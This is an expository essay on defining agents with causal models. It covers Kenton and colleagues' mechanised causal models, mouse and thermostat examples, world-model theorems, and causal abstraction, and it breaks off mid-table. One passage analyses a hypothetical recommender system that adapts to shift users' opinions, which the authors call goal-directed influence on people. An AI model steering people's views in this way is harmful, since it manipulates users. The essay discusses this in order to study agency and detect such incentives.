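# Defining agents with coarse-grained causal models, and whether agency is a level of description

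## The question and the concepts it needs

An agent is ordinarily understood as something that acts in order to bring about an outcome, such as a person, a mouse after cheese or a firm setting its prices. Some researchers have tried to make this idea exact with causal models, which describe a system as a set of variables and specify how each one depends on the others. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offered what they call the first formal causal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. The models are usually small. One variable might stand for the direction a mouse runs and another for whether it eats, and the modeller leaves out nearly everything else about the mouse. The agent appears in the model only after someone has chosen the variables, which raises the question of how far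 its agency depends on that choice rather than on the mouse itself.

An older puzzle behind this is why assuming agents works so well if there are no agents among the particles and forces that physics describes. A complete physical description of a mouse would give the position and velocity of every particle in it, but it would not mention that the mouse wants cheese. Yet nobody predicts a mouse's behavior from its particles. Someone who knows that the mouse is hungry and that the cheese is usually on the right will predict that it goes right, and will usually be correct. People also predict what firms will do from their pursuit of profit, and they routinely predict each other in much the same way.

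Attributing wants to an object can also lead to correct predictions by accident. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone could claim that the rock wants to hold the water back, and the claim would lead to correct predictions as long as nobody changed the pipe. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would sit there just the same while the water ran past it, whereas a mouse that finds out the cheese has moved will run somewhere else.

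A thermostat is harder to classify. It turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, so it seems to pursue a goal. But if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues do not count an installed thermostat, by itself, as an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and place the thermostat at the low end, below a fish, which they place below a human.

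### A causal model of a mouse

*Discovering Agents* uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. Three variables describe the example: D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

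A structural causal model has a rule for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some noise. The model also specifies the probabilities of the noise. The rule for X uses D and a random slip, and the rule for U uses X and the random location of the cheese. For now, suppose the rule for D is that the mouse always heads right. An arrow runs from each variable to any variable whose rule uses it, which gives the graph D → X → U. The chance of cheese is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. It would have been 0.30 if the mouse had headed left.

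The model is causal because it also gives the results of interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an intervention overrides the rule for one variable and leaves every other rule unchanged. Suppose somebody picks the mouse up as it sets off and puts it down in the left square. The modeller deletes the rule for X and writes "X = left", and the chance of cheese drops to 0.10. D stays the same, since the mouse did head right. Intervening on X can change whatever X affects, but not the causes of X. This is a hard intervention, which sets a variable from outside. A soft intervention replaces the variable's rule with a different rule. If somebody scatters grit on the ice so that the mouse slips only one time in twenty, X still depends on D, but more reliably than before.

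| Change | Chance of cheese if the mouse heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Hard: somebody puts the mouse in the left square | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Soft: grit on the ice, so the mouse slips 5% of the time | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Soft: the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Right is still the better choice if grit is added to the ice, but left is better if the cheese is moved. We would expect a mouse that learned of the move to switch. A model in which D has a fixed rule cannot represent this switch, so researchers add mechanism variables, which stand for the rules themselves and can influence one another.

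In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines give the drug trial as the typical hard intervention. A coin flip decides who gets the drug, so a patient's age no longer affects who gets it. Adding $10,000 a year to people's existing incomes is a soft intervention, because their incomes still depend on education and family background. Eberhardt and Scheines also cite Campbell's argument that mental states allow only soft interventions. An experimenter can get someone to believe something, but if the belief had nothing to do with the person's earlier beliefs and experiences, it would hardly be that person's belief.

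An intervention doesn't need an experimenter or any other agent to carry it out, so using interventions to define agents doesn't make the definition circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way, and it has no essential connection with human action. A gust of wind that blew the mouse to the left would count as an intervention.

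None of this determines which variables to use. D is a direct cause of X only because the model has no variable for the mouse's legs. If it had one, D would affect X through the legs. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl point out that one event can count as a cause of another in one model but not in a closely related one, and that the modeller must decide what to reason about and what to leave in the background. They regard this as an advantage because it focuses debate on which model better represents the things people care about.

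A decision diagram adds labels that mark each variable as a chance variable, a decision or a utility. Kenton and colleagues, who call it a game graph, draw these as circles, squares and diamonds respectively. In the mouse's case, X is a chance variable, D is a decision and U is a utility, the quantity that the decision-maker tries to make as large as possible. The modeller keeps the rules for X and U but leaves the rule for D blank. Filling the blank means choosing a decision rule, which maps the available information to an action. The rational choice is the rule with the highest expected utility. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can observe before acting. D has no such arrow, so the mouse's best option is to head right, which gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse could smell where the cheese was, the diagram would need a variable for the cheese's location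 with an arrow into D. The best rule would then be to follow the smell, which succeeds 75% of the time.

Once someone fills in the decision rule, the diagram turns back into an ordinary structural causal model. Only the labels "decision" and "utility" therefore indicate that an agent is present, and nothing in the diagram justifies them. One could draw the rock in the same way, with D as the rock's width, X as the gap it leaves in the pipe and U as the dryness of the ground beyond. The rock's actual width is the one that maximises U. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume a causal model of an agent without much justification, and they want to use experiments to determine where the labels go.

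### From many states to few

If the three molecules of a gas have kinetic energies of 1, 2 and 6 units, their average is 3. The average would also be 3 if the energies were 2, 3 and 4, or if every molecule had 3. The temperature of a gas depends only on the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so it is the same in all three cases, and the individual energies cannot be recovered from it. Replacing the list of energies with the average is an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed states or variables with fewer, less detailed ones. Here the three energies are the micro variables and the temperature is the macro variable.

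Temperature leaves out most of the detail about the more than 10^26 air molecules in a real room, but for most purposes that detail doesn't matter. The thermostat's switch responds to the temperature, so swapping the energies of two molecules on the far side of the room makes no difference to whether the heater comes on. The mouse's variables are coarse too, since "the mouse is in the left square" covers a huge number of arrangements of its particles. Coarse-graining can go wrong, though, if states with the same macro value respond differently to the same intervention. Causal abstraction is the relation between two models in which intervening and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening.

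The energies of a gas's molecules determine their average. Two gases cannot differ in average energy unless they differ in the energy of at least one molecule, but the individual energies can change a good deal while the average stays the same. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. *Supervenience* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sums it up with the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The "cannot" matters because it would not be enough for A-differences and B-differences merely to coincide.

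The encyclopedia's example is a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes in the same places, because those supervene on the physical details of the canvas. But it has a different origin and would sell for much less, because origin and price depend on things outside the canvas. Something similar could be true of agents. Even if the mouse's desire for cheese supervenes on physical facts, those facts may include the mouse's surroundings and past as well as the particles inside it.

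Supervenience is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes it as a pattern of covariation, and some philosophers have worried that this pattern is only a sign that one thing determines another, not the determination itself. Someone who thinks agents are real can accept that they supervene on physics, and so can someone who thinks observers project them, provided that the physical facts include the facts about the observers.

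Temperature is also an example of multiple realisation, which means that many low-level states, sometimes of very different kinds, lie behind one high-level state. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate around fixed positions, temperature corresponds to a different quantity than in a gas. In a plasma the molecules have broken up, and a vacuum can have a temperature with no molecules in it. These cases come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. Thermostats are another example, since some contain a metal strip that bends and others contain a chip. Philosophers of mind took up the idea after Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that an octopus can plausibly feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike a human one, so pain is unlikely to be identical to any single kind of brain state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*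 extends the idea to chemical, biological and social types, which would include firms.

An example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn connects this with prediction. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials a 9 and then a 1. Anyone who knows what he is trying to do can predict that he will dial another 1. His physiology is a poor guide, because a physiological account would at best link one way of learning the emergency number to one series of muscle movements, and there are endless other ways to learn the number and press the key. A single generalisation about people who want to report an emergency covers all of them, and someone who looked only at neurons and muscles would miss it.

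Philosophers disagree about how much follows from multiple realisation. David Lewis replied to Putnam that claims of identity hold within a domain. The winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction, and pain could likewise be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature seems to support Lewis, because it is a textbook case of successful reduction even though the reduction works differently for a gas and a solid. Multiple realisation helps explain why coarse descriptions are so useful, but it doesn't settle whether they pick out anything beyond the physical states in each domain.

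### What a test for agents could show

The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the everyday way of predicting agents the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever those beliefs and goals make rational. People adopt the stance because it works. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Dennett sometimes extends it even to a thermostat.

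Since someone could take the intentional stance towards the rock as well, we need a test that separates the rock from the mouse. One test is to change the consequences of a system's behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. Another is to check whether the intentional stance predicts the system better than a plainer description does. But two people could agree on every test result for the mouse and still disagree about whether they had discovered an agent or just found a convenient way to talk about a lot of particles.

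One possible answer is that agents exist regardless of how anyone describes them. On this view, the mouse was an agent before anybody thought of the variables D, X and U, and a modeller who chooses variables that don't show its agency has made a mistake.

One can also hold that agents are real patterns at one level of description, where a level is a vocabulary of variables and the regularities that can be stated in it. On this view, there is an agent in the vocabulary of choices, squares and cheese but not in the vocabulary of particles, much as no single molecule has a temperature. The modeller doesn't decide whether the regularities hold. Dennett suggests something similar in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, where he remarks that some patterns in human affairs absorb physical variation.

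Or perhaps observers project agents onto the world, somewhat as stargazers see a hunter in Orion. The mouse's movements are real, as the stars are, but being an agent would be observer-relative, meaning that a system is an agent only in relation to someone who describes or uses it in a certain way.

These views differ on an example from MacDermott and colleagues. Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler, and he would water it less if the grass needed less. A model with one variable for the sprinkler and one for the grass represents him as an agent. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to that "frame", their word for the chosen set of variables. He can still walk around his garden, though, and a different set of variables would show this. Someone who thinks that agents exist whatever the description will reply that Mr Jones is still an agent and the small model does not represent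 him as one. Someone who places agents at a level of description will care which set of variables supports the better regularities. Someone who thinks that observers project agents can accept literally that his agency is relative to the frame.

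## Testing for agents by changing the consequences of their actions

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is the agent's decision rule, or all of its decision rules if it makes several decisions. The definition concerns what the system would do, so watching the system isn't enough to apply it. A definition based only on actual behaviour, such as one that measures how well a goal compresses a description of that behaviour, may count the rock in the pipe as an agent along with the mouse.

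### Variables for the rules

Kenton and colleagues represent a mouse that changes its rule by giving each ordinary variable its own mechanism variable. The mechanism variable's value is the rule for how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. A causal model that contains mechanism variables and lets them influence one another is called a mechanised causal model.

The mouse's model then has six variables: D, X, U and three mechanisms, M_D, M_X and M_U. M_X is the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, which starts at 0.75. M_U is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, which starts at 0.9. M_D is the mouse's decision rule.

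Heading right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives the earlier figure of 0.70. The gap between heading right and heading left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), or 0.4. If somebody moves the cheese so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the gap becomes −0.4, and a mouse that knows about the move will change its rule. It should also change its rule if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way (p = 0.25). If both happen, the changes cancel out and right is the better choice again.

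Much of the work on causal models in machine learning assumes that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. For example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but altitude affects temperature by the same physical law in all of them. The mouse violates this assumption because its rule depends on where the cheese usually is. Kenton and colleagues look for agents by checking for such violations.

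The mouse has to know about the change, though. If somebody secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse will head right as usual, and we can't learn from this whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make this concrete by imagining that somebody puts the mouse in the squares repeatedly. Intervening on a mechanism means making the same change in every round, so that the mouse can learn about it. Measuring a mechanism means watching many rounds after the mouse has finished learning. Intervening on an ordinary variable means changing it in a single round, for example by moving the mouse to the left square, when it is too late for the mouse to adapt.

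### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues use what they call leave-one-out causal discovery to find out which variables directly affect which. To test whether W directly affects V, an experimenter fixes every other variable by intervention, sets W to one value and then to another, and checks whether the probabilities of V's values change. If they change for at least one setting of the other variables, she draws an arrow from W to V. She repeats this for every other pair.

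With p fixed at 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so there is an arrow from M_U to M_D. With q fixed at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 also makes it switch, so there is an arrow from M_X to M_D. There are no arrows in the other direction, because training the mouse to follow a different rule doesn't change the ice or where the cheese usually is. There is also no arrow from the pipe's mechanism to the rock's, because the rock does not respond to a wider pipe.

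The mouse chooses a direction based on what it learned in earlier rounds. The arrow from M_U to M_D therefore doesn't run backwards in time, even though the mouse chooses before it gets any cheese in the current round.

This method gives the right arrows almost by definition, because an arrow means that one variable responds to another when everything else is held fixed. But it can take many experiments. To show that an arrow is absent, the experimenter has to try every combination of settings of the other variables, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional two-valued variable. Kenton and colleagues think automatic discovery is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

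### Telling ends from means

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but we would say the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a way of getting it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the goal from the means by cutting variables off from their effects.

Suppose the experimenter makes cheese equally likely in either square, and the mouse learns this. Its position no longer affects whether it eats, so it has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, and it stops responding to changes in p. Position mattered to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese. U, which represents getting the cheese, has no downstream effects in the model to cut, so the mouse keeps responding to changes in q.

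The experimenter also needs to check that the mouse changes its rule because of what the rule lets it achieve. She can do this by making the mouse land in a random square whatever direction it chooses, so that moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its rule. If the rule still changes with the cheese, something other than the effects of the mouse's choice must be causing the change.

An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal edge if it passes both checks: V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W can no longer affect anything, and stops responding when V can no longer affect anything. Kenton and colleagues label V a decision and W a utility. For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from M_U to M_D, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent, and a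 model without terminal edges contains no agents. The labels depend on which variables the modeller included.

An example about recommender systems shows why the check on V is necessary. Some researchers worried that a system rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme opinions, because extreme people are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead, and concluded from a decision diagram that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that companies usually build such user models from past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommended content, the predictions would change too, so there is an arrow between two mechanisms that doesn't come from anyone's choice. The arrow is not a terminal edge, because predicted clicks have no effects to cut off and so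 the response never goes away. But the recommender's rule responds to the predictions, so it adapts indirectly to how its content changes people. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on people. They add that the researchers who made the proposal probably meant predictions made by another method, and that an ordinary decision diagram cannot show which method is meant.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

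Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure works if five assumptions hold. Suppose a diagram of a system correctly labels which variables are decisions and utilities and which agents they belong to, and we erase these labels. An experimenter who runs the procedure on the system will recover the original diagram exactly.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another, and to no other agent's. A decision is connected to a utility if it affects that utility other than through another of the agent's utilities. | Agents that share a utility, and decisions that do not affect the agent's own utility |
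| Whatever rules the experimenter installs, every agent plays a best response in every situation. | Mistakes, habits and agents that never hear of the change |
| An agent always breaks ties between equally good decision rules in the same way. | Switches for no reason |
| Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms. | Anything else that responds as a decision would |
| The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way. | Mechanisms that nobody can change |

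The procedure provably finds every decision. For any decision D with a path of arrows to a utility U, the experimenter can make each variable along the path copy the one before it, so that U is 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. The agent then chooses 1. When the experimenter flips the last rule, so that U is 1 if the agent chooses 0, the agent switches to 0. Its decision rule therefore responds to the mechanism of U, even with everything downstream of U cut off. If the experimenter now cuts D off from its effects, all decision rules are equally good, and the agent stops responding because it always breaks ties in the same way. The arrow from U's mechanism to D's is therefore terminal. A variable that is not a utility can't produce such an arrow, because once the experimenter has cut it off from its effects, changing its mechanism doesn't affect anyone's expected utility.

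However, the proof that the procedure never labels anything else a decision assumes that only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that something in the real world could pass the tests without being an agent. It shows that the results of the experiments determine the labels when the players are perfectly rational and nothing imitates them.

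A weaker result applies to less ideal cases. The procedure will find a decision if the model includes the utility, or some step on the way to it, and the agent cares about that variable enough to act on it. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Even under these conditions, the procedure may label some things decisions when they are not. The abstract of the journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), adds that the discovery method needs a given set of variables and certain assumptions.

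Kenton and colleagues think the assumption about connected decisions and utilities is the one most likely to exclude cases we care about. In one of their two examples, a robot helps a person whose preferences it does not know and must infer them from what she does. The robot and the person have the same goal, so the model has one utility that all their decisions affect. The procedure finds the right arrows but assigns every decision to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might check whether the decision rules in a supposed agent depend on each other in a loop, which could be a sign of two agents.

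In the other case, one agent's choice affects only somebody else's payoff. Suppose Anna's choice affects Ben's payoff but not her own, and Ben's choice affects Anna's. When the experimenter changes how Anna's payoff works, she has no reason to choose differently, since her choice doesn't affect it. The procedure therefore labels both her choice and her payoff as chance variables, and the model no longer represents her as an agent. But Ben responds to Anna's decision rule, so she could benefit from choosing a rule based on how he will react, as people do when they try to build a reputation. The assumptions rule this out because each agent treats the others' rules as given. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to influence others in this way.

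### Thermostats and frozen policies

An installed thermostat fails the test by itself, but if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the same way. Training the program in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The policy is frozen after training and is generally not an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

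Tom Everitt, a co-author, extended the idea to biology in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he thinks it reflects a decision by evolution. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans are an example, since we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

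A system qualifies as an agent quite easily if the test includes the process that created it. If a plumber picked the rock because it fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass, since she would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. Asking how quickly a system adapts, and to what, is more informative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring this with interventions on different timescales. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, whereas a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues borrow a scale from Dennett, in which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others.

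This helps with the frozen policy, because freezing a program doesn't always stop it from adapting. If a robot mouse's program is permanently fixed as "always head right", the robot will keep heading right after the cheese moves, and the verdict that it is not an agent seems correct.

Now suppose the robot has a sensor and its program is "go where the smell is". It will go left when the cheese is on the left, but it is applying the same decision rule to a different input. We can show this by leaving the cheese where it is and making the ice so slippery that the robot slides the wrong way three times out of four. The robot will still head towards the smell and will get the cheese only 25% of the time, although heading away from the smell would get it 75% of the time.

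But the program could also include a memory of the robot's last twenty attempts and an instruction to try the opposite direction if most of them failed. This robot would start heading away from the smell soon after the ice changed. Its program is still frozen, but Kenton and colleagues propose to measure a mechanism by watching how the robot behaves after it has settled down. Measured that way, its decision rule has changed because the consequences changed, so it is an agent by their test. One could reply that the whole program, including the memory, is a single rule that never changes and that the past attempts are just more input, but that is a different choice of what to count as the decision rule.

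Similarly, as MacDermott and colleagues note, people can teach language models some things in the prompt without further training. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that receive a description of how the environment has changed as an input and have to choose well without retraining. The conclusion about frozen policies is therefore right only for policies that cannot take in and use information about changed consequences. Kenton and colleagues' phrase "in general" allows for such exceptions.

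### What an adaptable agent has to know

The mouse can respond sensibly to the ice and the cheese only if it has learned how they affect its chances of eating. Richens and Everitt show that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They consider changes that somebody can make to a variable without knowing the values of the others, such as fixing its value, shifting it by some amount, or doing one of these with a certain probability. Given the best policy for every such change, one can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility.

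The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the mouse is on a dry floor, so it always ends up where it chose to go, and we don't know that the cheese is normally on the right 90% of the time. With probability r, which the mouse knows, somebody puts the cheese in the left square regardless of where it would have been. The chance that the cheese is on the right is then 0.9 × (1 − r). As r grows, the mouse keeps heading right until this chance drops to one half, which happens when r is about 0.44. By observing that switch, we can work out how often the cheese is normally on the right, since 0.5 / (1 − 0.44) is roughly 0.9.

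If the mouse is not quite optimal, the answer is less precise. Richens and Everitt measure how far an agent falls short by its regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If the mouse's chance of cheese could be up to 10 percentage points below the best available, it might switch anywhere between r = 0.39 and r = 0.5, and our estimate would lie between 0.82 and 1. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. The recovered model may omit weak causal connections. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

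Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. She can't experiment on them to relearn the job from scratch, so to judge well who is at most risk, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorems hold for almost all decision problems but fail in finely tuned ones. For instance, if a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average, no optimal choice would reveal that effect. The theorems also cover only decisions that don't affect the utility by changing the environment, which is why the floor had to be dry, though Richens and Everitt expect that the theorems can be extended.

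Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about agents that face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Their example is a maintenance robot that can achieve its goal either by repairing a machine in a series of steps or by finding an engineer. If the robot goes for the engineer, and we know that it is good at achieving its goals, we learn that the repair probably had the worse odds. By giving an agent many either-or goals of this sort, one can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

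√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.75 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.32 for sequences of five sub-goals, 0.09 for fifty and 0.03 for five hundred. An agent that fails often can still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue goals that are long enough.

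The formula gives nothing useful when n is 1. Richens and colleagues explain this by proving that an agent can be optimal for every goal it has to achieve with its next step even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. Single choices like the mouse's are therefore revealing when somebody changes the environment and informs the agent, but not necessarily when somebody changes only the goal.

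An agent also needs to know more to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals. Suppose two features of the environment change together at every step, and one causes the other. An agent that knows how the pair tends to change after each action can plan for any goal without knowing which feature is the cause. But if somebody interferes with one feature, the agent needs to know whether the other will change too.

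Richens and colleagues tested their method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that an agent's failure rate is limited on every goal. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

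These theorems don't imply that everything Kenton and colleagues would call an agent has a causal model of the world. A mouse that changes its behaviour when the cheese moves passes their test even if it couldn't adapt to any other change, whereas Richens and Everitt require good choices after every change of the kinds they consider. The perfectly rational players in the correctness theorem come much closer to meeting this requirement, which shows how demanding that theorem's assumptions are. The results also don't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues emphasise that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, meaning that someone could calculate the model from the policy.

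### Whether mechanism variables are the modeller's invention

All of these experiments assume that somebody can set and measure the mechanisms. That is easy enough for the ice and the cheese, but we can't see the mouse's decision rule, and our main evidence about it is which way the mouse goes. One might object that if nobody can set a mechanism, or measure it except through the ordinary variable it is supposed to explain, then the modeller has made it up. "The mouse's rule" would be a name for the modeller's summary of what the mouse has done. The mouse's behaviour would then cause the summary, and the arrow from M_D to D would point the wrong way.

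Ryan Carey made a related objection in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post. He agreed that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come with this division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers and thought the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

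Kenton and colleagues partly agree with the objection in their paper. They say that a modeller must specify how to measure and set every variable, including mechanism variables, because the variable's causal relationships are otherwise ill-defined. If nobody has specified how to measure or set a mechanism variable, it should not be in the model.

Everitt replied to Carey that repeated play provides a natural way to divide the variables. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a payout. Suppose there are two rounds. The program's rule in the second round depends on which machine it picked in the first round and what it won, and that payout depended on how the machines worked at the time. If we leave the first round's pick and payout out of the model, a direct arrow runs from how the machines work to the program's later rule. Finally,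 we treat the two rounds' rules as a single mechanism, which we set by setting the rule in both rounds and measure by looking at the later one. The procedure then correctly labels the pick a decision and the payout a utility, although the modeller began with only picks and payouts.

I find this a good answer for the slot machines and the mouse. An experimenter can change the ice for a month and then watch where the mouse goes, but she doesn't control whether it switches. She could even set the mouse's rule by training it to go left.

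The separation between slow mechanisms and fast ordinary variables is less convincing where there are no rounds, or where an agent can change its rule in the middle of one. A driver who hears on the radio that a bridge has closed may decide, before the next junction, to drop a plan she has followed for years. The news is an ordinary event within a single trip, but it changes her rule. With people, unlike the ant, there is another way to run the test. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a human in plain language that the consequences of an action have changed. An experimenter could tell the driver about the bridge before she sets off and ask which way she would go. Her answer would give some evidence about her rule apart from the route she actually takes.

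## When a high-level causal model is faithful to a low-level one

Doctors used to regard total blood cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease. Researchers tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered the total. In some experiments a higher total led to more heart disease, and in others to less. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, explain these conflicting results with an example from Spirtes and Scheines. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol (LDL), which is bad for the heart, and high-density cholesterol (HDL), which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL.

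An intervention on total cholesterol is ill-defined because its effect depends on how somebody carries it out. The total supervenes on the amounts of LDL and HDL, meaning that those amounts fix the total, but this doesn't guarantee that setting the total has a definite effect.

### The consistency condition

Rubenstein and colleagues relate two structural causal models with two functions. The value map, τ, translates each low-level state into a high-level state. The intervention map, ω, translates each low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is consistent with the low-level one if, for every low-level intervention i that the modeller allows,

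τ(P_L[i]) = P_H[ω(i)]

Here P_L[i] gives the probabilities of the low-level states after intervention i, and P_H[ω(i)] gives the probabilities of the high-level states after the translated intervention. The equation requires two calculations to give the same probabilities. On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then coarse-grain the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then apply it in the coarse model.

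The intervention map must also reach every intervention in the high-level model and preserve order. If one low-level intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold of their translations. Suppose two quantities always cancel out, so their sum is always 0. Leaving the system alone then gives the same probabilities as setting the sum to 0. Without the order requirement, an intervention map could translate "do nothing" as "set the sum to 0", and the high-level model would describe an intervention where none had occurred.

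Averages sometimes meet the condition. Suppose a room has two heaters and four thermometers, and each extra kilowatt from either heater raises the four readings by a total of 8 degrees. One heater might warm mainly the nearest thermometer while the other warms all four equally. Raising the heaters' average output by one kilowatt adds two kilowatts in total, so the readings rise by a total of 16 degrees and their average rises by 4 degrees. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging works for any linear model of this kind, provided that every cause has the same total effect and the allowed interventions set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. LDL and HDL have different effects, so their average fails the condition, as their sum does.

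### Two ways to coarse-grain cholesterol

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's LDL level L and HDL level H can each be 0, 1 or 2, and their risk of heart disease, on a scale from 0 to 4, is D = 2 + L − H. We could summarise the two levels by their total, T = L + H, or by their balance, B = L − H.

| L | H | Total T | Balance B | Risk D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
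| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The high-level model that uses the balance, B = L − H, is faithful to the detailed one. Its value map turns the state (L, H, D) into (L − H, D), and its intervention map turns "set L to 2 and H to 1" into "set B to 1". The high-level rule for risk is D = 2 + B. If we set L to 2 and H to 1 in the detailed model, the risk is 3, and the value map gives B = 1 and D = 3. If we translate the intervention first, we set B to 1, and the high-level rule also gives D = 3. Setting L to 1 and H to 0 also translates to setting B to 1, and the risk is again 3. Rows in the table with the same balance always have the same risk, so the two routes agree in all nine cases. They also agree when we don't intervene and when we set the risk directly.

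The total fails because three rows have a total of 2 but risks of 4, 2 and 0. The intervention map turns all three interventions into "set T to 2", but a high-level model can make only one prediction for that intervention, so it must be wrong about at least two of the three.

The experiments could have conflicted because they changed different kinds of cholesterol. In the same example, suppose everyone starts with L = 1 and H = 1. If researchers test only diets that change LDL, totals of 1, 2 and 3 go with risks of 1, 2 and 3, and the model D = T is exactly right. If they test only diets that change HDL, the same totals go with risks of 3, 2 and 1, and D = 4 − T is exactly right. Neither model is consistent with the detailed one for both sets of diets, so a high-level model is faithful only relative to a set of allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues make the same point about their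 own examples, which would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

### Stricter definitions

Rubenstein and colleagues call a high-level model that meets their condition an exact transformation of the low-level one. Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this condition is too permissive, and they add requirements one at a time.

| Notion | What it requires |
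|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two routes agree, given particular probabilities for the background conditions |
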